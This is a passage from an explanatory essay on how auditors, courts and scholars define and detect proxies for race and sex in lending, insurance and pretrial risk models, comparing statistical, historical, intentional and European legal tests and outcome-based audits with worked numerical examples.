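In the third case, adding the missing data removes the need for a proxy. This may be true of the invented lender. If family wealth explains why its Black borrowers default more often, recording family wealth would make zip code useless, and zip code would stop being a proxy for race under this definition. Whether a variable is a proxy thus depends partly on what other data the model has. In the Huntington's case, however, more data would only help the model find better proxies.

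Tschantz considers testing the condition by experiment. An auditor could retrain the model on data in which P no longer reveals race, and see whether the model stops using P. For the invented lender, the auditor could reweight the records so that both zip codes are 45% Black. The default rate in both would then be 7.25%, and the model would ignore zip code. But the result can depend on how the auditor breaks the link. Shuffling the zip codes randomly among the applicants would also stop them from revealing race, but it would remove everything else they reveal. The sickle cell test would then look like a proxy for race, because nobody would use test results shuffled among patients.

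### The omitted-variable test

Auditors usually check the condition with the omitted-variable test, which adds race to the model and leaves P unchanged. The test is named after omitted-variable bias, in which correlated features absorb the effect of a variable that a regression leaves out. An auditor can measure how much of a feature's weight comes from race by fitting the model with and without race.

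Suppose a model predicts an outcome from two features that each correlate with race at 0.3 but don't correlate with each other. All variables are standardized, so a weight of 0.5 means that raising the variable by one standard deviation raises the prediction by half a standard deviation. Race has an effect of 0.5 on the outcome. The first feature has no effect of its own, and the second has an effect of 0.4.

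| | Correlation with race | Weight without race | Weight with race | Share of weight lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 100% |
| Second feature | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 27% |

When race is missing, each feature absorbs 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of race's effect. This is all of the first feature's weight but only about a quarter of the second's. An auditor who looked only at correlations with race could not tell the two features apart. Kraemer's definition would not separate them either, since race correlates more strongly with the outcome (0.62) than either feature does.

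If "at least in part" means that any loss of weight makes a feature a proxy, then both features in the example are proxies. The generality problem also returns, because when race has an effect that the other inputs don't capture, adding race to the model will change the weight of almost every feature that correlates with race, at least slightly. An auditor can avoid this problem by measuring the share of the weight that is lost, but must also consider how large the weight was. A useless feature that correlates with race at 0.03 would go from a weight of 0.015 to 0, a loss of 100% that hardly affects anyone's score.

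An auditor who looks only for weights that fall when race is added to the model would also miss proxy effects that make a weight too low. Suppose the second feature correlated with race at −0.3 instead. Its weight would be 0.25 without race and 0.40 with it, so the model without race would give the feature too little weight because of its link with race.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2007) used the test in a study of car insurance. Insurers had begun using scores based on customers' credit histories to set prices, and critics suspected the scores were proxies for race. The FTC's staff checked whether the scores still predicted claims after controlling for race, ethnicity and income. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2007) show how much, on average, using the scores changed each group's predicted claims.

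| Effect of scores | African Americans | Hispanics | Asians | Non-Hispanic whites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the controls | +10.0% | +4.2% | −4.9% | −1.6% |
| With the controls | +8.9% | +3.5% | −4.8% | −1.4% |

For African Americans, the controls removed 1.1 of the 10 points, and the FTC interpreted that reduction as the scores' proxy effect. By the omitted-variable test, then, the scores were mostly not a proxy for race. But they still raised African Americans' predicted claims by 8.9% after the controls, so most of the disparity that prompted the suspicion would remain even if insurers removed the entire proxy effect.

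Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove the weight that features get from their link to race. As Prince and Schwarcz describe the method, the company trains the model with race included, so that the other features keep only the weight they have for other reasons. When it scores people, it enters the population's average value of race for everyone. In the example with two features, the first then has no weight and the second has a weight of 0.40. If the two racial groups are the same size, the gap between their average scores shrinks from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.24. Deleting both features would close the gap but would also discard the second feature's real contribution.

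### When zip code predicts for other reasons

The legal scholar Hellman (2025) argues in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that this approach misses a case most people would consider a clear proxy. In this case, which she calls "Unintentional Redlining", a bank trains a lending model on data with no racial labels. The model uses zip code to predict repayment and, as a result, disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. But zip code also correlates with income and wealth, so it would probably still predict repayment to a significant degree after controlling for race. On her reading of Prince and Schwarcz, it is therefore not a proxy for race.

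Hellman says their condition requires P to predict the outcome *only* because of its correlation with the protected attribute. But they wrote "at least in part", so zip code could still count if some of its usefulness came from race. Her objection does hold if none of its usefulness comes from race. The table compares the original invented lender with a second one whose borrowers' default rates depend only on where they live.

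| Default rate | Original lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| White borrowers, north | 5% | 5.5% |
| Black borrowers, north | 10% | 5.5% |
| White borrowers, south | 5% | 9% |
| Black borrowers, south | 10% | 9% |
| All northern borrowers | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| All southern borrowers | 9% | 9% |

If neither lender uses race, their models are identical, and each refuses 89% of Black applicants and 18% of white ones, as before. Adding race reduces the effect of zip code from 3.5 points to zero for the first lender and leaves it at 3.5 points for the second. So zip code is entirely a proxy for race at the first lender and not a proxy at the second, even though both make the same decision about every applicant when neither uses race.

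Prince and Schwarcz could accept this result. If zip code predicts default at the second lender because southerners have less wealth, they would call it a proxy for wealth and treat any complaint about its effect on Black applicants as one of ordinary disparate impact. Their definition is meant to draw this distinction. But an auditor who finds that a variable isn't a proxy for race hasn't shown that using it is harmless. Hellman and others have considered definitions based on the history behind a correlation or the decision-maker's intentions, which can treat redlining differently.

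### When the learning method distorts the test

The figures in the two-feature example assume an ordinary regression, which gives each feature the weight that best fits the data. Many machine learning methods depart from this to avoid fitting noise. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, which tends to spread weight across correlated features. Lasso regression uses a different penalty that reduces some weights to exactly zero, so it may keep one of two similar features and drop the other.

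Tschantz considers the extreme case of two features that always equal each other and the outcome. Ridge regression gives a weight of about 1 to either feature alone and about 0.5 to each when both are present. An auditor will therefore conclude that whichever feature they start with is partly a proxy for the other. Lasso may give all the weight to either one, and a small change in the data can move the weight to the other. An auditor can determine which feature matters only by knowing how the features arise.

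Ridge can also distort the result when the features are merely similar. Suppose race has an effect of 0.5, and a feature that correlates with race at 0.9 has no effect of its own. In an ordinary regression, the feature's weight would fall from 0.45 to 0 when the auditor adds race. With a ridge penalty equivalent to adding 0.5 to the variance of each variable, it falls only from 0.30 to 0.16. About half of the weight remains, so a feature that is useful only because of its link to race appears to be useful in itself. An auditor may do better to fit a separate ordinary regression for the test, but that will show how the feature relates to the outcome, not necessarily why the company's model uses it.

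Models such as random forests and neural networks have no single weight for each feature, so the auditor must choose another measure of how much the model uses each one. Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge that the approach could become very complicated for the kinds of models AI produces.

### The need for race data

An auditor can calculate influence without knowing anyone's race, but the omitted-variable test requires each person's race and outcome. Without race, the two lenders above have the same records and models, so nobody could tell which lender's zip code is a proxy.

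Companies often lack this information. The FTC obtained policy data from five firms with 27% of the American car insurance market, but insurers had no records of customers' race or ethnicity, so FTC staff had to get that data elsewhere. The staff also lacked street addresses and the premiums customers paid. In a dissent, Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour objected that the resulting database relied on several layers of assumptions and didn't reflect any actual insurer's practices.

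Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could allow or even require companies to collect data on protected attributes, but they also see risks. A company that learns how well race predicts its costs may be tempted to use it, and a court might object to a legal requirement to put race into a model, even if the purpose is to remove the effects of race. Datta and colleagues, whose method also needs data on protected attributes, argue that an auditor may justifiably infer those attributes because the audit's purpose differs from the audited model's.

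Using imputed race makes proxies seem less dependent on race than they are. In the two-feature example, suppose the auditor's estimate of race correlates with actual race at 0.8 and its errors are unrelated to everything else. Adding the estimate lowers the first feature's weight from 0.15 to 0.06 instead of to zero, because the feature still contains some information about race that the estimate lacks. As a result, 40% of the feature's weight would appear to be unrelated to race, even though the feature is a pure proxy.

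The errors are harder to predict when the auditor tests zip code with estimates of race that are based on addresses. Including such an estimate in the regression can reduce zip code's predictive power even where that power comes from local wealth, which would make zip code look more like a proxy for race than it is. If the estimate came from zip code alone, the regression could not separate their effects.

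## Definitions that turn on history, intention or law

Under the omitted-variable test, zip code is not a proxy for race at the second invented lender, where default rates depend only on where borrowers live. Someone might still call it a proxy because of how Black families came to live in the southern zip code, or because of what the lender hoped to achieve by using zip code. The lender's records contain neither fact. Some philosophers, judges and legal scholars define proxies by facts like these and give correlation a smaller role or none.

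### Past discrimination as the explanation

In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson asks what makes a feature a proxy, a question that comes before any technical fix. She distinguishes this from the practical problem that a model denied zip code will use another feature in its place. Her earlier paper, *Algorithmic Bias* (2021), described proxies as seemingly innocuous attributes that correlate with socially sensitive ones. According to Hellman's account of the theory, Johnson now considers the focus on correlation "a red herring".

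Under the new theory, a feature is a proxy for a protected group if past discrimination against that group explains why the feature picks out the people it does. The paper's subtitle, "proxies aren't intentional; they're intentional", uses the word first in its everyday sense of done on purpose, and then in the philosophical sense of being about something. Johnson claims that a feature can be about race even if nobody meant it to be.

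Suppose banks and sellers in the invented northern zip code once turned away Black buyers. Those families settled in the southern zip code, where houses gained less value, and their descendants have less money to fall back on. This history explains both who lives in the southern zip code and why its residents default more often. Zip code is then a proxy for race at both invented lenders, and an auditor can conclude this without knowing any applicant's race.

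Johnson's theory doesn't require a variable to correlate with race today. Suppose a third zip code was almost entirely Black in 1940, when banks refused to lend there, and its houses still sell for little as a result. People of all races have since moved in and out, leaving the area with the same racial mix as the rest of the city. If a model marks down residents because of the low house prices, it uses a feature that reveals nothing about anyone's race, so even the weak correlational definition doesn't count it as a proxy, but Johnson's theory does. Some of the people the model harms will be white newcomers, which makes the harm harder to describe as racial. A defender of the theory could reply that the model prolongs the effects of the banks' refusals, whoever now bears them.

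Under this definition, the result of a sickle cell test isn't a proxy for race, as we would expect. The gene variant is more common in some racial groups because it protects against malaria, which was widespread where their ancestors lived, and not because of discrimination.

Hellman objects that a historical account probably misclassifies the Facebook group. People with a genetic disease, and their relatives and friends, would seek each other out even in a society that had never discriminated against them, so on that account membership would not be a proxy for genetic risk. In Prince and Schwarcz's original version, the group campaigns on behalf of African Americans. If past discrimination in medicine explains why the campaign exists and who joins it, Johnson's theory would reverse their verdict and make membership a proxy for race, not for genetic risk.

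A more general difficulty is that discrimination helps explain much in the United States. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* traces the lower average socioeconomic status of African Americans to the discrimination they experience. That would make income, and anything that depends on it, a proxy for race. In the earlier example, commuting by bus would also be a proxy, because it correlates with race only through address. Most weak correlates of race have a history of this kind, so the generality problem may return in a new form.

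Johnson looks for "a significant, explanatorily robust connection" between the feature and the protected group, which suggests that a minor contribution from past discrimination would not be enough. But an auditor would then have to judge how much of a pattern discrimination explains, which historians dispute even for well-documented cases such as segregated housing. Hellman once proposed, and later criticized, a similar definition that also requires the feature to correlate with the protected trait today. Her definition would exclude the third zip code but leave income and bus commuting on the list.

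An auditor who followed Johnson would start with the variables that have the best-documented history. These might include addresses in areas where banks once refused to lend, inherited wealth, and arrest records from places with a history of discriminatory policing. Pet ownership and flashlights would come much lower on the list, even if they predict race well.

### Intention in American law

American constitutional law considers the decision-maker's purpose. Massachusetts used to give veterans a lifetime hiring preference for state civil service jobs. Women could not hold most military positions at the time, and 97.7% of veterans were men. If half of all adults are men, being a veteran has a Bayes factor of about 42 for being male, more than twice the figure of 19 that Sharma mostly used. But in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat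 the preference as sex discrimination. It would have counted as discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its adverse effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it.

A legislature therefore passes the test even if it foresees the harm and accepts it. On Johnson's theory, the same preference would be a proxy for sex, because nearly all the people it helped were men as a result of women being excluded from military jobs.

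Under the intention test, a bank uses a proxy for race if it picks out certain zip codes in order to avoid Black borrowers, but not if its model selects the same zip codes without anyone having that aim. The life insurer isn't using a proxy for genetic risk either, because nobody chose the Facebook group as a way to reach people with that risk. Hellman points out that on this view machine learning would involve almost no proxies, unless someone told the program to find them.

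An auditor applying the test would spend less time on the data and more on the people who built the model. The auditor would look for their reasons for adding each variable, the alternatives they rejected, and what they knew about its link with race. Correlation can still be evidence of motive, because a lender that insists on keeping a variable that strongly reveals race but hardly predicts default will struggle to give an innocent reason. The drawback is that a company can protect itself by not thinking about race at all, even if its model refuses 89% of Black applicants.

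A Justice Department memorandum applies an intention test to neutral criteria in general. Attorney General Pam Bondi sent it to all federal agencies on 29 July 2025 as guidance for organizations that receive federal money. According to the passage Hellman quotes, neutral criteria that function as proxies violate federal law if someone designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". The memorandum's examples are "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting. The CFPB's lending rule of April 2026 uses a very similar test.

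Unlike the test in *Feeney*, the memorandum's test covers attempts to help a group as well as attempts to harm one. It would treat a university's preference for applicants whose parents never finished college as unlawful if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students. The same reasoning could apply to a lender that replaces zip code with another variable to approve more Black applicants, so an auditor's recommendation to make that change could become evidence of intent.

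The law is less settled than the memorandum suggests. Under Supreme Court rulings, a neutral trait counts as a proxy only if there is intention, but Hellman notes that existing law doesn't make clear whether intention is enough. Legal scholars disagree about whether a university may deliberately use neutral criteria to increase racial diversity.

### Inextricable links in European law

Under European law, a decision can be direct discrimination even if nobody intended to discriminate. One way to establish this is to show that the decision relied on a trait "inextricably linked" to a protected one. In *Dekker* (1990), for example, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a decision based on pregnancy as sex discrimination. An employer or lender can hardly ever justify direct discrimination, whereas a proportionate reason can excuse indirect discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011),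 the Court ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums even though sex helps to predict claims.

British courts, whose case law developed alongside the EU's, require an "exact correspondence". Everyone the rule disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but the rule need not disadvantage everyone who has it. If D stands for being disadvantaged by the rule, this means that

Pr[T = t | D] = 1,

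while Pr[D | T = t] can be small. The standard example is *James v Eastleigh* (1990), about a swimming pool that let in people of state retirement age for free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so only men aged 60 to 64 had to pay when people of the other sex and the same age did not. This was discrimination against men even though it left most men unaffected.

The Court of Justice has been less strict. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, since anyone may have a religion or belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. Such a ban also affects people who wear large political badges, so the overlap with religion isn't exact. Kelly-Lyth's *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023) cites Gerards and Xenidis's observation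 that the Court has never settled whether the overlap must be nearly 100% or whether 90% or even 80% is enough.

Weerts and colleagues turn these rulings into a framework with two conditions, which correspond to capacity and influence. The first is the inextricable link, which they suggest checking for by asking whether the person would have met the criterion but for the protected characteristic. A man of 62 would have had free entry to the pool but for his sex. A same-sex couple in a country that bars them from marrying could say they would be married but for their sexual orientation. Weerts and colleagues conclude that direct discrimination seems to require a deterministic relationship, while a probabilistic one is enough for indirect discrimination.

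Second, the criterion must have had a significant influence on the outcome, though it need not be the main cause. A "but for" link in the background isn't enough. Weerts and colleagues imagine a woman who works at a women-only gym and loses her job for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She would not have had access to the room but for her sex, yet the employer dismissed her for the theft.

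They also distinguish simple proxies, which are single variables, from complex ones, which are sets of variables that are inextricably linked to a protected characteristic only in combination. Suppose a boys' school began to admit girls some years ago. Having attended the school doesn't show that a person is male, because many of its graduates are now female, but everyone who attended it and is above a certain age is a man. A hiring rule that required both would be inherently discriminatory, although neither condition would be by itself. The courts have yet to show how complex a combination they would accept. The largest component that Yeom and colleagues found has 58 inputs, far more than any of these examples.

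For simple proxies, Weerts and colleagues look for a causal explanation as well as the statistical patterns they found in the census data. The explanation is clear for "husband" and "wife", since a person of the other sex would have been in the other category. It is less clear for birth in Laos, because a person of another race might still have been born there. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice rejected a claim of direct ethnic discrimination against a Danish lender that asked for extra proof of identity from customers born outside Europe's free-trade area. The countries of birth that Sharma's test flags most clearly might therefore not meet the European standard.

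Redlining probably fails it too. Of the southerners the invented lender refuses, 80% are Black. That overlap fails the British test and would meet the European one only on the most generous reading. Some Black southerners could argue that their families would live in the north if not for their race, but the link with race is still only a strong tendency. The lender would face a claim of indirect discrimination and could try to justify its model.

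The Facebook group is harder to classify. Friends and relatives without the gene variant can join, so membership doesn't correspond exactly to having the variant, but many of the members who have it would not have joined if they didn't. The EU's equality directives also don't list genetic information as a protected characteristic, so a claimant would have to connect it to one that is listed, such as disability.

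Weerts and colleagues intend the framework to identify clear cases and warning signs, so a model that passes may still discriminate directly in other ways. Kelly-Lyth and two coauthors of that framework argue elsewhere that this can happen when a model learns from biased human decisions. If past recruiters preferred men, a model trained on their choices may learn to select for traits that are common among men, such as slow speech, active verbs and certain sports. None of these traits is inextricably linked to sex, but Kelly-Lyth compares the result to a recruiter's unconscious bias, which already counts as direct discrimination in the UK.

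This argument also covers some predictions that look accurate. Slow speech might predict higher sales, but only because the employer's clients prefer to deal with men. The model would be predicting whom the clients will like. European law doesn't let an employer use its clients' preferences to justify direct discrimination, so an auditor would need to examine how the company chose and recorded the outcome as well as which inputs it used. Weerts and colleagues leave this kind of discrimination aside because the courts have developed no clear test for it.

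### Traits that help to make up race

All of these definitions treat race and its possible proxy as separate things. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, questions this separation. It begins with Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who applied for US citizenship when the law restricted naturalization to white people and people of African birth or descent. An appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood, born at Amritsar" was white, and the Supreme Court ruled that he was not. The judges used facts such as his caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace to decide what his race was, rather than establishing his race first and then noticing that it correlated with those facts.

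The article argues that many supposed proxies are in this way "historically constitutive of race itself". It also finds no formal property that judges use to recognize a proxy. Courts have treated geographic location and ancestry as proxies, but have declined to find proxy discrimination in the use of pending criminal charges or of hairstyles closely associated with race. Algorithm developers now make similar choices, relying on what the article calls "racial intuition". The article argues that these choices are political and that the law should regulate them.

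The article criticizes the idea of purging the effects of race from a model's inputs, as Pope and Sydnor's method tries to do. The method needs a race column that is separate from the other columns. But whoever filled in that column, whether the person it describes or an institution, may have relied on ancestry, birthplace or appearance. If those facts help determine the recorded race, it makes little sense to ask what they would predict with race held constant.

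The objection is stronger for some variables than for others. An applicant who moves from the southern to the northern zip code is still recorded as the same race, so an auditor can sensibly compare Black northerners with Black southerners. But an auditor can't sensibly compare Black people with and without African ancestry, because people without it would rarely be categorized as "Black". An auditor who accepted the article's argument would pay particular attention to traits that people use to decide who belongs to a race, such as ancestry, hair, names and language.

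A broader version of the argument would also cover the redlining case. Hellman describes the philosopher Lily Hu's "thick constructivist" view, which holds that some of the correlations machine learning finds reveal what it means socially to be Black. If living in a neighborhood with few banks and low house prices is part of what it means to be Black in America, a model that penalizes the neighborhood is responding to race directly. The 200 white southerners are a problem for this view because the model treats them identically. The Facebook group doesn't raise this problem, because joining a group is clearly not part of having a gene variant.

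Hellman thinks we can often avoid the metaphysical question. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, we should treat the refusal as disability discrimination whether we call wheelchair use a proxy for disability or a part of it. Her reply works only when the two descriptions lead to the same result, and she concedes that some traits could be part of race on Hu's view without qualifying as proxies.

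### Asking what the label is for

The table applies three of the definitions to five cases, using the history supposed earlier for the invented lender.

| Possible proxy | For | Past discrimination | Intention | Inextricable link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook group | Genetic risk | No | No | Unclear |
| Zip code, chosen by a model | Race | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Preference for veterans | Sex | Yes | No | No, as it also disadvantages men who never served |
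| Women's college, marked down by a hiring model | Sex | Probably, as many colleges once excluded women | No | Yes |
| Preference for first-generation students, adopted to raise diversity | Race | Probably | Yes, if an intention to help counts | No |

No two columns agree throughout, and Hellman doubts that more examples would show which definition is right. Each definition matches one way that people use the word "proxy", and no further fact makes one of them the true meaning. She thinks the question is practical, and that to call P a proxy for race, in the sense that matters, is to say that we should treat a decision based on P as if it were based on race. Such a decision needs a much stronger justification, but it isn't automatically wrong.

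Hellman supports this with an example from voting. If Sarah can't attend a club meeting, she can sign a form that lets Paul vote for her. Paul is her proxy because she chose him, whether or not their opinions correlate. If the club's president could instead appoint anyone to cast Sarah's vote, that person might count as her proxy under the rules, but we would have good reason to object, because a vote is supposed to express the voter's own choice. Whether someone is a good proxy in voting therefore depends on the purpose of voting, and Hellman argues that the same is true of discrimination.

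Two questions decide what counts as a proxy. The first is whether discriminating "because of" race refers to a person's reasons or to causes. Hellman imagines Jack, who consciously rejects race as a factor but unconsciously rates a Black candidate as less qualified. If "because of" refers to reasons, Jack hasn't discriminated because of race, and only the intention test can define a proxy. If it refers to causes, he has, and the statistical and historical definitions remain possible. Hellman accepts the causal view, which excludes few variables by itself because race has some causal connection with most facts in a lender's files.

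The second question, why the law protects race at all, does more to narrow the list. Hellman's answer is that treating people differently by race is especially likely to demean them. A trait is therefore a proxy for race only if using it would express something similar. She applies this to three cases:

- Marking down graduates of Wellesley, which is widely known as a women's college, expresses much the same thing as marking down women, so attendance is a proxy for sex.
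- Zip code is plausibly a proxy for race in the redlining case, because people associate refusing loans by neighborhood with the history of race. She considers this a closer call.
- First-generation status is not a proxy for race, even if a university chose it to increase diversity, because preferring such students doesn't express contempt for anyone.

The last verdict contradicts the Justice Department's memorandum. Hellman doesn't give a verdict on the Facebook group under her own account. A person's genes may influence whether they join, so the causal condition is probably met, but it isn't obvious that the law's reason for protecting genetic information is that using it would be demeaning.

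Hellman also suspects that Johnson is answering the practical question without admitting it. Johnson wants to describe what features are about, but she uses cases that feel "morally dubious" to help identify which features are proxies. Johnson, who calls this method fallible, could reply that a feeling can be evidence of a relationship without being part of it, as pain is evidence of a broken bone.

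Hellman's account depends heavily on her answer to the second question, which she doesn't defend in the paper. If the law protects race because Black Americans have suffered accumulated disadvantages, a lender that adds to those disadvantages through zip code would have to justify its decision, whatever that decision expresses. Her account also favors traits whose link with race is widely known. An auditor following it would examine names, neighborhoods and historically Black colleges, but might pass over 100 harmless-looking features that together identify race with an AUC of 0.92, because nobody would see an insult in them. Hellman could answer that the meaning changes if an auditor reports that the features identify race and the lender keeps using them.

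## Whether to audit a model's inputs or its outcomes

An auditor who has tried all of these definitions still has either a very long list of suspect variables or a shorter one that depends on a disputed theory. The auditor could instead measure the model's outcomes for each racial group. For the invented lender, that means comparing the refusal rates of Black and white applicants, regardless of which variables led to the refusals. A middle course is to keep the inputs but change their weights.

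### Why restricting inputs may not help

In *The Input Fallacy*, the legal scholar Gillis (2022) argued for judging lenders by outcomes. She considered three restrictions a regulator might impose: banning protected attributes, banning their proxies as well, or allowing only variables on an approved list. In her view, all three reflect a habit from when lenders used a handful of variables, and none reliably prevents a model from using race.

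Gillis tested the idea on mortgage records collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, to which she added simulated defaults. She trained a random forest on 2,000 borrowers, using more than 40 variables but excluding race, and applied it to 2,000 others. A larger share of the white borrowers than of the minority borrowers had low predicted risk. She also checked how well the other variables predicted two attributes that American lending law protects. The AUC was 0.84 for whether a borrower was older than the area's median age and 0.90 for marital status. These figures bear on race only by analogy. But lenders have long used most of the variables, so an approved list of familiar variables could also reveal a good deal about protected attributes.

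Deleting race can even widen the gap between groups. Gillis illustrated this with a simulation in which ability is equally common in both groups but colleges discriminate against minority applicants. The following numbers are invented. Half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants for a loan have high earning ability. High-ability borrowers default 4% of the time and the rest 12%, so each group's default rate is 8%. The lender can't observe ability, but it knows who went to college:

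| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| High-ability people who went to college | 80% | 40% |
| Other people who went to college | 20% | 10% |
| Predicted default rate, using college only | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Predicted default rate, using college and race | 8.0% | 8.0% |

If the groups are the same size, the model without race predicts a default rate of 5.6% for people who went to college and 9.4% for everyone else. It overestimates the risk of Black applicants because it can't account for the fact that not going to college is weaker evidence of low ability for them. Adding race to the model removes this overestimate on average.

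For the invented lender with two zip codes, deleting race had the opposite effect, roughly halving the gap in predicted risk. Gillis argues that nobody can tell in advance whether including race will widen or narrow the gap, so someone has to measure it. In an earlier version of the simulation, Gillis and Spiess found that restricting a model's inputs can have little effect on disparities and can increase gaps in price. They discussed testing a lender's pricing rule in a controlled environment, which is possible because an automated rule, unlike a loan officer, gives the same answer each time. Gillis later proposed that agencies such as the CFPB measure disparities directly.

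Because the defaults are simulated, we can't infer from her results how large the disparities are at real lenders. The results show that restrictions on inputs can fail, but not how often.

### What excluding every correlate would leave

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) studied the same problem with records of real decisions. Their data cover all 1,460,462 arraignments in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. At an arraignment, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and New York law at the time allowed the judge to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. Yang and Dobbie limited their main analysis to 264,379 cases in which a Black or white man was released, because only released defendants can miss court. Black men accounted for 76% of these cases.

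The 11 inputs are similar to those in the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that at least 40 jurisdictions had adopted. The assessment's designers left out race, education and neighborhood so that it would not treat defendants differently because of race. The table shows how the outcome and some of the inputs differed by race.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Prior misdemeanor convictions (average) | 1.09 | 2.29 |
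| Prior failures to appear in court (average) | 0.86 | 1.89 |
| Facing a drunk-driving charge | 12% | 4% |
| Facing a drug charge | 18% | 20% |
| Average income in the county of arrest | $84,500 | $76,300 |
| Missed a court date in the current case | 10% | 16% |

All 11 inputs had statistically significant correlations with race, but in a sample this large, even a correlation of 0.004 is significant. The percentages above imply a correlation of about 0.14 for drunk-driving charges but only about 0.02 for drug charges. Every input the researchers tried therefore meets the weak correlational definition of a proxy, but statistical significance does not show that an input reveals much about race.

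A rule against all correlates of race would therefore leave this model with no inputs. Yang and Dobbie think the same would be true of most real models. They also found that the designers of risk scores choose what to exclude without a clear principle. The federal parole board, for example, dropped employment and education from its score because it considered them "heavily correlated with race", but kept prior convictions. All the tools Yang and Dobbie reviewed used some measure of past or current offenses.

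### Correcting the weights

Yang and Dobbie propose two corrections that keep every input. They explain them with an imaginary group of 50 Black and 50 white defendants. Of these, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white ones have a criminal record. An ordinary regression that includes race predicts the chance of missing court as

0.038 + 0.541 × record + 0.330 × Black,

where "record" and "Black" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the designer leaves race out, the weight on a record rises to 0.707. People with a record are about 50 percentage points more likely to be Black than people without one, so the record takes over about half of race's weight of 0.330. The extra 0.166 is what Yang and Dobbie call the proxy effect. It raises the predicted risk of everyone with a record, and more of those people are Black.

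The first correction, Pope and Sydnor's method, is to train the model with race included and then enter the average value of race for everyone when predicting. This returns the weight on a record to 0.541, and two people with the same record always get the same prediction.

For the second correction, the designer trains the model only on white defendants and applies it to everyone. Race can't influence the weights, because everyone in the training data is white. Yang and Dobbie see a further advantage. If the police treat Black people unfairly, Black defendants' records may partly measure policing, so white defendants' records may be a better guide to how past conduct relates to missing court.

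| Model | Weight on a record | Average predicted risk, white | Average predicted risk, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 0.541 | 20% | 80% |
| Race left out | 0.707 | 32% | 67% |
| First correction | 0.541 | 37% | 64% |
| Second correction | 0.666 | 20% | 53% |

Both corrections leave a gap, because more of the Black defendants have a record. Neither correction changes the record itself, so if the police arrested a Black man for something they would have ignored in a white man, the arrest still counts against him. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that this problem would remain, as would racial bias in how officials measure the outcome.

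They then simulated what would happen if New York had used each model to release the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

| Model | Black share of those released | Share of those released who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race left out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| First correction | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Second correction | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Across the whole city over the five years, the first correction would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants than the model without race, and the second about 3,100 more. The first would have led to about 76 more missed court dates. The best argument for the corrections is that they lose very little accuracy.

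The gain is also fairly small, although Yang and Dobbie call the reduction in detentions substantial. Leaving race out raised the Black share of those released by 5.9 percentage points, and the first correction added another 0.9. The model without race would release about 46% of Black defendants and 63% of white ones. With the first correction, the white rate falls to 61% and the Black rate rises by less than a point. When judges release 70% of defendants, the first correction adds 0.4 points to the Black share, and the second slightly lowers it.

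The proxy effects were small because race added little predictive power. Among defendants with the same values on the other inputs, Black defendants were only 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court, so leaving race out changed the other inputs' effects only slightly. Being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 2.6 points in the model with race and 2.8 points in the model without it. Every input was correlated with race, but the total proxy effect was modest, so counting correlates would have given an auditor a poor idea of how much harm they did.

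An outcome auditor would probably still object to the release rates of 46% and 61%. Yang and Dobbie count only direct and proxy effects of race as unwarranted, so the remaining gap is warranted by their definition. Someone who thinks past discrimination produced the longer criminal records won't accept that definition.

The corrections may also work less well on larger models. In *Orthogonalizing Inputs* (2024), Gillis points out that the first correction assumes the model has accurately separated the effect of race from everything else. Learning methods that penalize large weights can violate this assumption, just as they interfere with the omitted-variable test, and similar models can then give quite different outcomes. Yang and Dobbie's ordinary regression with 11 inputs mostly avoids this problem, but a lender's model with 1,000 inputs might not. Both corrections also require a race column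 that is separate from the other inputs, and it is doubtful that traits that help to make up race can be separated from it.

### Comparing whole models

In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, the legal scholar Frank Fagan suggests another way to avoid judging variables one by one, which is to compare whole models by their total proxy power. This is roughly how strongly a model's variables together stand in for a protected attribute. Under his proposal, a lender choosing between two equally accurate models should use the one with less proxy power.

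Fagan's example is a bank that predicts default from whether customers have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they hold. Each variable explains half of the variation in default risk. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both variables lose all their predictive power, so they were only proxies for divorce. If another variable predicted default equally well and was unrelated to marital status, the bank would have to switch to it. For cases where the alternative is somewhat less accurate, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on proxy power.

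This approach avoids part of the generality problem. Auditors don't have to decide whether a variable that correlates with race at 0.03 is a proxy, because the variable just adds a little to the total. They can also use the approach to choose between models when every input correlates with race. In the New York simulation, a court that treated failure rates of 8.38% and 8.40% as equal could prefer the first correction over the model without race, even though both use the same 11 inputs.

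However, the result depends on how the court measures proxy power. If it uses the correlation between inputs and race, the two invented lenders whose borrowers default for different reasons have equal proxy power, because their applicants and models are identical. If it uses the weight that zip code loses when race is added to the model, the first lender's model has a lot of proxy power and the second's has none. Examining whole models instead of single variables doesn't settle which measure is right.

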